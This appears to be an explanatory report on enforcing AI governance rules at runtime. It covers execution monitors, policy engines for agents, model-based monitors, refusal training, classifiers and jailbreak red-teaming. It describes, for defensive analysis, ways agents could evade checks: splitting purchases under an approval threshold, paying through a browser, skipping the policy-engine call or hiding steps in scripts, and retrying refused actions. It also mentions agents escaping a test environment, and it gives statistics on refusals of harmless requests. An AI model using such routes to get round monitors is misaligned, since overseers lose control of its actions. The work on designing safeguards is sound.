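| $x$ | The kind of action | Creating a purchase order |
| $r$ | What the action affects | A vendor record |
| $\phi$ | The condition | The vendor is on the approved list |
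| $\delta$ | The decision | Allow or deny |
| $\epsilon$ | The evidence | A signed record of the decision |
| $o$ | The owner | The procurement department |

A vague commitment leaves some of these parts unspecified. In "our model will not be used for emotion recognition at work", the actor might be a customer's application, the action might be inferring an emotion, and the resource might be a recording of a face or voice. The condition is that the person is at work, which the system usually cannot determine. The commitment also leaves out the evidence and the owner.

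Once the places are full, Koch judges how suitable the control is for enforcement at runtime, using six criteria:

- Timing: whether someone must prevent the harm before the action, or can assess it afterwards.
- Observability: whether the machine has the relevant facts before the action.
- Determinacy: whether someone can write the policy as a crisp rule.
- Judgement: how much social or ethical judgement each case needs.
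- Reversibility: how hard a mistake is to undo.
- Evidence: whether logs can show clearly what the control did and who was responsible.

The answers indicate which layer should handle a requirement. Governance sets goals, thresholds and exceptions. Design-time constraints are limits fixed when the system is built, such as which tools the agent can reach. Runtime checks act during operation, and assurance covers monitoring and review. Whatever the layer, ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a human by default. Koch applies this approach to five requirements for the procurement agent.

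| Requirement | Suitability for runtime enforcement | Main controls | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved vendors only | High | A restricted vendor directory, plus a check of the vendor's ID before each order | Signed record of the lookup, decision and order |
| Human approval above EUR 5,000 | High | A gate that checks the amount and the approver's authority | Approval token, requester's identity and time |
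| Access only to systems needed for procurement | High to medium | Narrow credentials, plus authorisation for each tool | Permissions issued, access logs and refusals |
| Fair, explainable and contestable supplier ranking | Low | Careful ranking design, audits, and human review of exceptions | Audit reports and a register of exceptions |
| Attributable and replayable actions | Medium to high | Logging during operation, with storage and replay afterwards | Full trace of tools, inputs and results |

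The approved-vendor rule works because the agent has the vendor's ID before it places the order, and the ID is either on the list or not. It works better if the agent's designers never gave it access to other vendors. But the check is simple only because people already did the difficult work of deciding which vendors belonged on the list. If they approved a supplier that mistreats its workers, the check will allow every order placed with that supplier.

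The approval gate is just as simple. The agent compares the price with EUR 5,000, a figure Koch chose for illustration, and holds any larger order until an authorised person approves it. An agent that split an EUR 8,000 purchase into two orders of EUR 4,000 would pass a gate that checked each order separately. Koch therefore wants evaluators to ask whether a control can account for earlier steps. A company could add up the orders to each vendor over a period such as a month, but somebody would have to decide how long that period should be.

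"Fair and contestable" is different because nobody can list in advance every consideration that makes a ranking unfair. A programmer could still write a check, such as requiring at least one small supplier in the top five. The check would run reliably and leave a clean log, but a ranking could pass it while treating most small suppliers badly. Such a check lacks what Koch calls policy fidelity, which requires a control to preserve the meaning of the objective behind it. For the ranking, Koch recommends audits and human review instead. These act later and less predictably, but a reviewer can listen to a supplier's complaint.

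Koch's method has not been tested empirically. Koch calls the work a "position-plus-method paper" and leaves trials on real agents to future work. Koch also relied on public summaries of the ISO standards. The six criteria draw partly on older computer-science research into which policies a monitor can enforce, but they are rules of thumb with no weights for combining them, so two careful teams might put the same requirement in different layers. Even a well-placed guardrail can make mistakes, especially if it has to classify content rather than look up a vendor's ID.

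In *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, Catapang (2026) proposes three gates at each stage of a model's life, for measured performance, legal compliance and environmental impact. A model that missed a threshold could not move to the next stage. Catapang preregistered a plan for evaluating the gates but reports no results yet.

### Rules that carry their exceptions

Koch sends requirements that need a lot of judgement to people. Other researchers try to keep more of the judgement inside the rule by writing down its exceptions. They use SLEEC rules, a format that Townsend and colleagues introduced in 2022 and that is named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns behind it. Each rule has a default, "when this happens, do that", followed by any number of "unless" clauses that replace the default with another duty.

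*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents nine such rules for a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients with diet and exercise in a rehabilitation centre. One applies during training sessions.

| Condition | What the robot must do |
|---|---|
| The patient is not exercising | Show the next exercise after one minute |
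| Unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected | Encourage the patient |
| Unless the robot has already encouraged the patient | Ask on its screen how the patient wants to continue |
| Unless the exercises have caused physical problems | Announce that the session is suspended and alert a nurse |

The default serves the patient's health. The on-screen question puts the patient's wishes ahead of finishing the exercises, and the call to the nurse puts safety ahead of both. A rule to "encourage exercise" alone would not have made those priorities explicit.

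The order of the clauses also matters, because in the formal version an exception takes effect only if every condition above it is true. If a patient stops early because of pain and the robot has not yet encouraged them, it encourages them. If a patient finishes all the repetitions and then reports pain, the robot moves on to the next exercise. This order was partly deliberate. De Sanctis and colleagues wanted the robot to distinguish low motivation from physical trouble before it interrupted a session, and they say that its ordinary programming, outside these rules, should handle severe problems. Someone who read the table as plain English might still expect the nurse to come first when a patient reports pain.

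Another of the nine rules covers consent. When someone asks for a patient's training or medical data, the robot shares them unless the patient has not consented or the person lacks authorisation, in which case it refuses and explains why. Because sharing is the default, the robot will share the data if the system fails to register that consent is missing. A rule that refused by default and made consent the exception would fail more safely, by withholding the data. The rule also treats consent as a single yes or no and ignores the purpose of the request, although European law ties consent to a specific purpose.

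To enforce the rules, a monitoring program turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the room is too warm". A formal model of the rules determines which duty applies, and another program translates that duty into tasks for the robot. Writing these programs involves small decisions. In the published code, "too warm" means 26 degrees Celsius or more, while the comment beside it reads "Above 26 Celsius". The difference matters little for room temperature, but a rule about pain or distress would also need a numerical threshold.

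De Sanctis and colleagues tested the enforcer on 750 cases with random conditions, after working out which duty the rules prescribed for each. The enforcer selected the prescribed duty every time. It added 76.1 milliseconds on average, and never more than 104, between a change in conditions and the robot's receipt of an instruction. In tests on 110 artificial rule sets, evaluation time rose roughly with the square of the number of clauses, which would matter only for sets far larger than the robot's.

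These tests show that the software applies the rules faithfully, but not that the rules are right, because the researchers derived the expected answers from the same rules. For example, if a test case had an injured patient whom the robot had not yet encouraged, the robot would pass by offering encouragement. The trials used a small wheeled robot, and the researchers entered the conditions directly, so no camera or microphone had to detect whether a patient was struggling. They demonstrated only the training rule on a humanoid robot, and that prototype could not yet handle time limits such as the one-minute rest.

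Four academics who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed the content of the rules, but no patients or nurses took part. The review led to changes, including a new rule for patients who complain of being tired. The reviewers disagreed about the consent rule. Two thought its exception protected the patient's autonomy, while another saw only a legal duty, and De Sanctis and colleagues adopted the latter view. The robot would behave the same way under either reading, but the choice could matter to whoever revises the rule when the law changes. An enforcer can apply only the rules it is given, and the researchers acknowledge that theirs may still miss ethically relevant situations.

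### Where the meaning gets lost

Researchers designed Koch's agent and the rehabilitation robot on paper or in a laboratory. Two studies from November 2026 examine how people try to turn values into rules in their ordinary work. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who build or govern AI systems that combat human trafficking. The interviewees worked in law enforcement, business, research and survivor support. Most people in this field want to end exploitation, so a lack of good intentions cannot easily explain why they build such different systems.

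Some of them treated building a forced-labour risk score as a technical matter, but whoever chooses the indicators also decides which suppliers will look suspicious and which workers will go unnoticed. One interviewee described a platform that sorts supply chains into low, medium and high risk using external data. Earlier research that Do-Ngoc and Carmel cite found that commonly proposed signs of labour trafficking also appear in ordinary job advertisements for migrants, so a score based on those signs could flag a lawful employer and miss a careful criminal.

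The score may also measure risk to the wrong party. Another interviewee pointed out that a company can reduce its own risk by avoiding a suspicious supplier, which does little for the people who work there. In van de Poel's terms, the value was freedom from forced labour, the norm was to find risky suppliers, and the requirement was a risk score. The company can improve that score without freeing anybody, even though each step from value to requirement sounds reasonable.

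Conflicts between values can disappear in the same way. An investigator who searched the dark web thought exploitation overrode privacy, and said of personal data, "I'm going to exploit those data points as I see fit". A second interviewee, who also built tools for police, thought identifying individuals put a system in "a completely different category" of risk, and accepted that avoiding it would weaken investigations. Both could say their systems respected privacy, since the investigator did protect the data he or she held. The difference would be visible only in which records each system linked. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend that developers state such trade-offs openly, including who decided them and why.

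Other concerns never reach the stage of a trade-off. Do-Ngoc and Carmel asked someone who looked for trafficking patterns in visa, travel and financial records whether demographic indicators might lead to racial profiling. The person replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". An engineer cannot write a rule against a harm that nobody on the project has put into words. Existing categories can also hide a harm. The interviewee who built police tools objected to a vulnerability classification that prioritised only women and children, because under it no man could count as highly vulnerable.

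Missing context was as much a practical problem as an intellectual one. A developer assessing forced-labour risk at sea from vessel and administrative data knew that the data left out much of what was happening to the crews. With more resources, the developer would have spent time with the people the tool was meant for. The fellowship funding the work provided neither the money nor the connections to do this, and the prototype remained unfinished.

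Some teams did build a concern into a design. One considered collecting photographs to help its screening tool distinguish workers with similar names. Frontline staff were in favour, but the team left the photographs out because it decided they could do workers too much harm. Another team built a support chatbot on the assumption that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. It has no accounts, records no internet addresses, resets after two hours without activity and includes a button for leaving quickly. These features follow Koch's advice to limit a system at design time, though the team reached them by thinking about its users. An assessor who examined only the finished software might not realise that photographs had been left out to protect workers.

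Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed people about their work but did not watch them do it. They spoke to no survivors or affected workers, and 14 people are too few to show how common each problem is in such a varied field.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations build responsible-AI principles into machine-learning systems in use. It coins the term "policy-to-code gap" for the distance between stating a principle such as fairness and telling a developer what to implement, what to measure and what result should trigger action.

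Many of the reviewed approaches still depend on a person to turn a principle into a rule or threshold. People interpret the same principle differently, so their systems differ. Governance frameworks emphasise different values, with little agreement on which should prevail in a conflict. The resulting rules can also go out of date when a law, a model or its data changes. Several of the studies use "policy as code", in which a program blocks the release of a model that fails a check or lacks required evidence. The program applies checks consistently, but a person must first choose what it checks.

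Many of the 44 studies in this review describe prototypes, and few tested their mechanisms over long periods in real organisations. The reviewers also had trouble applying their own written selection criteria consistently. When they assessed 455 full papers, their agreement score was 0.28, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. They settled the disputes by discussion, but another team might have selected a somewhat different set.

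One study in the review examined 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. Their developers mostly logged ordinary technical information, such as training results, and rarely recorded fairness measures, so in Koch's terms the place for evidence was often empty. A later auditor could see that a project included a fairness library, but not whether the deployed system treated people fairly.

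Often no one is responsible for this work either. Nirujan and colleagues found that organisations struggle to decide who should define, build, check and maintain governance requirements, because the work crosses several professions. Among the anti-trafficking interviewees, a technology developer assigned the ethical questions to whoever applied the technology, and the dark-web investigator left the final decision to the courts. By the time a case reaches court, the developers have already chosen the indicators and the data.

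Responsibility can also become unclear within a large company. Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, assessed a multinational with more than 50 business units and one AI charter. The charter named principles such as fairness, privacy and explainability, and each unit had to work out its own way of complying. Units interpreted the guidance locally, had difficulty turning it into working practices, and assigned responsibility for risks inconsistently. During the study, in 2024, head office was still developing a way to check compliance. The researchers proposed shared minimum standards and a central team of advisers, with each unit adapting the details to its own business.

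Better records would help with several of these problems. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that developers write down their assumptions, the concerns people raised, the trade-offs they made and the alternatives they rejected. A supplier with a bad risk score could then challenge the choice of indicators as well as the arithmetic. But Nirujan and colleagues found in their review that documentation written by hand after development soon falls behind the code and data it describes. Someone must also be assigned to update the recorded reasons whenever the rule changes.

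## Which rules can be enforced while a system runs

Koch's six criteria for choosing runtime controls are rules of thumb, but the older research behind them includes a mathematical proof. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider studied execution monitors, programs that watch another program's steps and stop it before it takes a forbidden one. Firewalls and most operating system file protections work this way. Schneider proved that no execution monitor can enforce certain kinds of rules.

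### What a monitor can stop

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file, which could keep downloaded software from leaking a user's documents. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. Once it has, the monitor terminates the program at its first attempt to send a message. The monitor allows every other step.

The monitor has information about the steps the program has taken so far in this run and the step that comes next, but not about later steps or what the program would have done with other inputs. Schneider turned these restrictions into three conditions that a rule must meet. Let $\sigma$ be a run, a finite or infinite sequence of steps, and let $\Pi$ be the set of runs a system can produce. A policy $P$ accepts or rejects the whole set, while $\hat{P}$ accepts or rejects a single run.

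Under the first condition, each run passes or fails on its own:

$$P(\Pi) \iff \forall \sigma \in \Pi : \hat{P}(\sigma)$$

Under the second, nothing that happens later can repair a breach. If a finite run $\tau$ fails, so does every run $\tau\sigma$ that continues it:

$$\neg\hat{P}(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall \sigma : \neg\hat{P}(\tau\sigma)$$

Under the third, a breach shows after finitely many steps. If a run fails, its first $i$ steps already fail, for some number $i$:

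$$\neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i : \neg\hat{P}(\sigma[..i])$$

The second condition is strict because a monitor can't rely on a program to correct a breach later. The program might stop at any moment, leaving the breach uncorrected.

Computer scientists call a rule that meets all three conditions a safety property, whether or not it prevents harm. "The robot never displays the colour green" protects nobody but is a safety property, while "The robot eventually calls a nurse for a patient in pain" does protect people but is not a safety property.

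Four typical commitments fare differently under these conditions.

| Commitment | Safety property? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes no payment above EUR 5,000 without approval | Yes | An unapproved payment is a breach within one run, and no later step undoes it |
| The company eventually honours every deletion request | No | However long a request has waited, the company could still honour it |
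| The system makes errors at equal rates across groups | No | The rates depend on many runs |
| The company uses data only for the stated purpose | No | The same steps can serve a permitted purpose or a forbidden one |

### Payments and deletion requests

The payment rule remains enforceable even if the monitor has to add up orders to catch split purchases, because the total depends only on steps the agent has already taken. A more serious weakness is that the rule may not cover every way of paying. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that a rule about sending messages works only if its writers have found them all. Similarly, a check on the purchase-order tool won't stop an agent from paying through a web browser.

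The deletion rule fails whether or not it counts a long delay as a breach. Suppose a request has waited for a year. If the rule counts this as a breach, it fails the second condition, because the company could still delete the data tomorrow. If it doesn't, it fails the third condition, because a company that ignores the request forever never reaches a step at which the breach can be detected.

A 30-day deadline turns the rule into a safety property, since a deletion request still open on day 31 is a visible and permanent breach. A monitor that can only stop the program still cannot enforce the deadline, because stopping the program neither deletes the data nor stops the clock. Schneider used a similar rule about waiting times to show that execution monitors can enforce only safety properties, but not all of them. If the deadline counted program steps instead of days, the monitor could enforce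 it by halting the program just before the limit, but the data would not be deleted.

The monitor therefore needs the power to act. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), analysed monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others, which they call edit automata. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions, let the program continue as if they had gone through, and release them once the series is acceptable. Databases handle transactions similarly. For example, a rule might require any program that does anything to eventually perform an audit. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding back every action until the audit step arrives. If it never arrives, none of the program's actions takes effect.

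This trick fails when an action needs a response from outside. As Ligatti and colleagues note, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and wait for the reply before deciding whether the program may send it. An AI agent that negotiates with suppliers would often run into this limit.

Holding actions back also fails when obligations overlap. In another of their examples, a program must eventually close every resource it opens, but it always opens a new one before closing the previous one. Each resource is eventually closed, but at least one is always open, so a monitor that holds actions back until all resources are closed would never release them. Deletion requests at a busy company overlap in the same way.

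Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Enforcing the GDPR* (2023), avoid the problem by letting the monitor carry out the deletion. They sort events into those the monitor can suppress, those it can cause, and those it can only observe. The monitor can only observe a user's request, but it can cause the erasure, either at once or after any chosen delay of up to 30 days. In tests on three web applications, ordinary operations took up to about ten times as long as in versions without privacy enforcement, but still less than 75 milliseconds. If the company has shared the data, the monitor can notify the recipient but cannot control the recipient's copy.

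### Equal error rates

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a rule about sets of runs. One example is a requirement that a service's mean response time, taken over all its runs, stay below one second. A run with a very slow response may be acceptable if the others are fast, so nobody can tell from that run alone whether the service meets the requirement. The same is true of a rule that error rates be equal across groups. One wrongly refused loan does not break the rule, and a monitor that follows a single application cannot measure how often the system wrongly refuses people from another group.

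One way around this is to treat a long series of decisions as a single run. A fairness shield is a program that does this by changing some of a classifier's decisions to keep the gap between groups below a threshold. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the example of a system that has made 1,000 decisions, accepting 50% of applicants from group A and 35% from group B. A shield that accounts for this history could accept 50% of A and 72% of B in the next 1,000 decisions. The gap in the second batch exceeds the threshold, but the gap over all 2,000 decisions is small. If each group had the same number of applicants in both batches, the overall acceptance rates would be 50% and 53.5%.

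The shield keeps the totals close by treating later applicants from group B much better than earlier ones, which doesn't help applicants the system has already rejected. It also needs a known or learned forecast of future decisions. According to *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026), all earlier shields guaranteed a fair total with certainty, but only at fixed intervals. The paper's own shields provide a high probability of fairness in the short term and add a long-run guarantee.

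Error rates are harder to control than acceptance rates. A shield can count acceptances as they happen, but it can count errors only if it receives data on which decisions were wrong. For example, a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Data used only for a stated purpose

To enforce a limit on purpose, a company has to know where data went and why someone used them. An ordinary monitor can't establish even where the data went, because whether a secret influenced an output depends on what the output would have been with a different secret. Clarkson and Schneider illustrate this with a system that prints 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If a monitor blocked the first two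 choices, the system would always print the secret and break the rule. Blocking runs can never break a safety property, so this rule is not one.

Analysis before execution can do better than monitoring because it examines the program's text and can reason about runs that never take place. Schneider mentions proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys a policy, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. If the proof is valid, the program needs no monitor for that policy.

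Another approach tracks information as it moves. Hublet and colleagues built a system that gives every piece of user input a unique tag, and any value the program computes from that input inherits the tag. Every output is labeled with its purpose, such as "service" or "marketing". Before an output leaves, the monitor checks its tags and blocks it if any tag belongs to someone who has not consented to that purpose, unless the application claims another legal ground.

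The monitor does not verify the label or the claim. A developer could label an advertisement "service", and Hublet and colleagues state that no automatic check can establish whether a claimed legal ground is valid. They consider data minimisation, the duty to collect no more data than a purpose requires, impossible to monitor. Large companies also face the problem of labelling all the data they already hold. In *Approaches and Challenges to Purpose Limitation across Diverse Data Uses* (2024), Rituraj Kirti described how Meta annotates its data and checks how the data flow between systems, and said that translating purpose limits into code was not yet a well-defined concept in the industry.

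None of this settles what it means to do something for a purpose. Tschantz, Datta and Wing, in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), propose that an action is for a purpose if it belongs to an optimal plan for achieving that purpose. An auditor first models the workplace as a set of states $s$ and actions $a$, with probabilities for what each action leads to. A reward $r_p(s,a)$ measures how far an action serves purpose $p$. Someone who cared only about $p$ would choose actions to maximise

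$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i \, r_p(s_i, a_i)\right]$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The plan must also contain no redundant steps.

Their example is a hospital doctor who sends a patient's X-ray to a private practice that the doctor owns. The hospital allows this only for treatment. In the auditor's model, the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis nine times out of ten, and a diagnosis is worth 12 points. If the X-ray was clear, diagnosing the patient at once earns 12 points, while sending the X-ray away first earns only $12\gamma$. Sending it was therefore not part of the best plan for treatment, and the audit finds a breach. If the X-ray was unclear, a doctor who cared only about treatment and one who cared only about the fee would both have sent it, and the log would be the same.

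An audit can thus prove that someone broke an "only for treatment" rule, but Tschantz and colleagues consider proof of compliance practically impossible. For a "not for profit" rule, an audit can prove compliance but not a violation. The log proves compliance if no profit-seeker would have produced it, and is otherwise inconclusive. In a survey they ran, people's use of the word "purpose" matched this definition much better than an earlier one, which asked only whether an action furthered the purpose. The audit's result still depends on the auditor's model. The model here assumes that a second opinion adds nothing to a clear X-ray, which a doctor could reasonably dispute. Building such a model is feasible for one kind of referral, but would be far harder for a company that trains many AI systems on the same data.

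### Rules over an agent's whole path

An AI agent decides its next step as it goes, so the same request can lead to different actions on different days. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that this leaves no single behaviour to verify before deployment. They propose a policy engine, separate from the agent, that checks each proposed action against everything the agent has done so far. Each policy $j$ is a function

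$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

where $A$ is the agent's identity, $P_i$ is its path up to step $i$, and $s^*$ is the action it proposes next. $\Sigma$ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy.

Schneider's rule about files and messages fits this form, and agents make it more pressing. Reading a customer database and sending an email are each harmless alone, but an email sent after the database read may leak the data. Ordinary access control checks only who is acting and what kind of action it is, so an agent with both permissions can combine them freely. An instruction in the agent's prompt makes the leak less likely but does not block it. The shared record extends the check to several agents. For example, a bank might have to keep staff who know about pending deals apart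 from its traders. The engine could then refuse an agent any action on the trading side once that agent had accessed deal data.

Such policies need careful wording. One sample policy from Kaptein and colleagues blocks a high-risk agent's external actions unless a human approval appears earlier in the path. Under that wording, approving the first email also allows the agent to send every later one.

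To reach a decision, the engine combines the policies into one score:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j \left(1 - \pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma)\right)$$

If the violations are independent, the combined score is the probability of at least one violation. Ten policies with a 5% risk each produce a score of 40%, so the engine might block an action that no single policy would block. The inputs also need to be real probabilities, and nobody yet has enough labelled records of agents' behaviour to calibrate them. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, which is developing such an engine and treats the numbers as severity ratings in its product. The paper reports no experiments.

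Kaptein and colleagues call compliance voluntary if the agent chooses to consult the engine and could skip the call. Compliance is enforced only if no action can execute without passing through the engine. In Kyvvu's product, the agent calls the engine before each step, so enforcement depends on whether the surrounding software lets the agent skip the call. An agent that can write and run code may also be able to reach a tool directly, or hide a forbidden step in a script that the engine treats as one action. Schneider had earlier set the same conditions for his monitors, which must receive every relevant step and be safe from tampering by the program they watch. Agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026, which shows that developers cannot assume such containment will work.

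Stopping a robot is not always safe, for example when it is halfway through lifting a patient. The control layer in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) can therefore start a recovery procedure or a rollback as well as interrupt the robot.

### When the monitor is itself a model

Schneider's proof assumes that the monitor recognises a forbidden step without error. That is realistic when the monitor only has to check whether a vendor's ID is on a list. Deciding whether an email gives away a trade secret takes judgement, and developers often leave it to a second AI model. The monitor can then perfectly enforce the rule "send no email that the model scores above 0.8", but it will still fail to meet the commitment to protect trade secrets if the model gives a low score to an email that reveals one.

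Kaptein and colleagues require a policy function to be deterministic, always giving the same answer to the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce each decision. This makes errors traceable but no less common, because a deterministic classifier can misjudge the same email every time. If an organisation uses one agent to judge another, Kaptein and colleagues treat the verdict as another step in the path, which a fixed rule can then take into account.

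The error rates can be large. In WebGuard, a study Koch cites, leading models without specialised safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites. In ToolSafe, another study he cites, checks at each step cut agents' harmful tool calls under attack by an average of 65%, which left about a third of them. The agents also completed about 10% more of their harmless tasks.

Errors also change what a monitor should do after it catches a forbidden action. Schneider noted that letting a program try a different step, instead of always terminating it, does not allow a monitor to enforce any more rules. But if the monitor is fallible, allowing another try can greatly increase the risk. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of forbidden attempts, each independently of the others. If it ends the run at the first catch, an agent determined to take the forbidden action has a 1% chance of succeeding.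 If it only refuses the action and the agent can try 100 times, the chance is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Automatically restarting a stopped agent on the same task also gives it extra attempts.

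## Technical limits in deployed AI systems and how they fail

A commercial AI system usually has several limits, because any one of them can fail. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests and runs classifiers on the text going in and out. Whoever builds an agent on the model decides which tools and passwords the agent receives and which networks it can reach. The provider, the company that sells access, normally keeps the model on servers it controls.

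| Layer | What goes in | What it decides | Who can switch it off | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The conversation so far | Whether the model answers or declines | The developer, by retraining, and anyone else who holds the weights | The model answers what it usually declines, or declines something harmless |
| Classifier | The request, the answer or the model's internal activity | Whether to block the exchange or pass it to another check | The provider, by changing a setting or threshold | Misses and false alarms |
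| Tool permissions and credentials | A proposed action, with proof of identity | Whether the tool or service carries it out | The administrator who issues access | The agent has more access than its task needs, or finds someone else's password |
| Network isolation | An attempt to connect | Whether a route to the outside exists | Whoever runs the machines, including a contractor | A wrong setting or a software flaw |
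| Hosting on the provider's servers | A request from an account | Whether the provider runs the model for that account | The provider | Someone steals or publishes the weights, or misuse goes unnoticed |

### Why a trained refusal is only a tendency

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text from many possibilities, each with its own probability. Refusal training makes the model more likely to decline requests that resemble those the developer wants it to refuse, but does not guarantee that it will. The training does not reliably remove the knowledge needed to answer, so a model may decline one version of a request and answer another.

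A missing credential is a barrier to an agent making a bank payment, because the bank's server rejects any payment instruction sent without a valid key. The server checks only the key, so the agent can't get the payment through by rephrasing the instruction or reasoning that the payment is justified. The payment can go through only if somebody issues a key or carelessly exposes one.

Refusal rates vary even between models from one company. *BioFirewall* (2026) compares three Claude models on screening biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 83% of the toxin sequences and 38% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 76% and 7%, respectively, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. Screening is itself a safety task, and a refusal could leave a toxin unexamined. Counting each refusal as a warning, instead of excluding it, changes the measured share of toxins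 detected by a factor of about ten.

Written instructions have the same weakness as trained refusals. Programmers can write rules for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a file called CLAUDE.md. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules in such files with built-in controls. Human annotators, applying a strict standard, found a matching control for only 4.4% of the rules, while an automated count found one for 16.6%. For most rules, then, the programmer depended on the agent to follow the text.

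A model that declines harmful questions may still act carelessly with tools. *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 agents on 2,000 cases, most of them in simulated environments such as an email account or a home-automation system. A scoring model marked the record of each run as safe or unsafe. The best agent, which used Claude 3 Opus, behaved safely in 59.8% of cases, and the average was 38.5%. The average was 68.4% in cases without tools, where an agent could only write something harmful, but 30.4% in cases with tools, even though most of those included no explicit attempt to trick the agent.

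In many of the failures, agents carelessly guessed at missing details, such as which of several Johns should receive an email, or passed on information without checking it. Zhang and colleagues also added a prompt that described ten common failures with examples, but it did little for weaker models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored below 70%. The scoring model agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200 runs, so small differences between agents' scores mean little.

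Developers have long since replaced those models, so the scores don't directly measure current ones. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), which has 580 scenarios on software frameworks that companies use in real products, states that safety has not improved in proportion to capability. But part of its evidence is the 2024 study, in which stronger agents were generally safer.

### Classifiers that check the exchange

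SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the OpenAI model occasionally included potentially hazardous biological information in its answers when tested without external safeguards. This is a reason to add classifiers even to a model that already refuses many requests. The best systems on SecureBio's test combine safeguards inside the model with others around it, and they refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts.

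Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples it generates from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the second version, which works in two stages. A probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the question and answer together. The system then combines the two scores:

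$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A higher $z$ means the exchange is more likely to be harmful, and the system refuses when $z$ exceeds a set value. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses calculations the model has already made.

Anthropic tested the classifiers by paying people to attack them. Participants looked for a single strategy that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

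| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost of the safeguard, against the older system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate checks on input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system, probe then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

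At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have uncovered about four vulnerabilities, so finding only one is encouraging. But the numbers are too small to show that the final system is more robust than the two designs before it. It also refused slightly more traffic than either, so its clearest advantage is its lower cost. Nobody in the programme found a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the final system, though experts outside the programme found such strategies for the two-classifier version after considerable effort.

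The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month-long trial on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended on 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Anthropic's summary calls 0.05% the refusal rate on "harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, some of which may have been harmful. The summary also compares it with the first version's 0.38%, which is an 87% drop. The drop is about a third when measured against the 0.073% for the older system in the table.

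Attackers keep looking for new strategies after a model's release. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for jailbreaks that would work generally against GPT-5.6, and planned to continue the searches while the model was in use. A measured block rate therefore applies only to the attacks that had been tried when it was measured.

### One million requests

Even an accurate classifier can block mostly innocent people if violations are rare. Suppose a provider receives one million requests, of which 100 break a rule. Its classifier catches 95% of violations (its recall) and mistakenly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests (its false-positive rate).

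| | Breaks the rule | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | about 5,000 | about 5,095 |
| Allowed | 5 | about 994,900 | about 994,905 |

Fewer than 2% of the blocked requests broke the rule. This share is the classifier's precision. If $b$ is the proportion of requests that break the rule, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.005 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.019$$

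Perfect recall would catch the remaining five violations but would not reduce the 5,000 false alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would reduce the false alarms to about 500 and raise precision to 16%. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here because a classifier that blocked nothing would score 99.99%, higher than this classifier's 99.5%.

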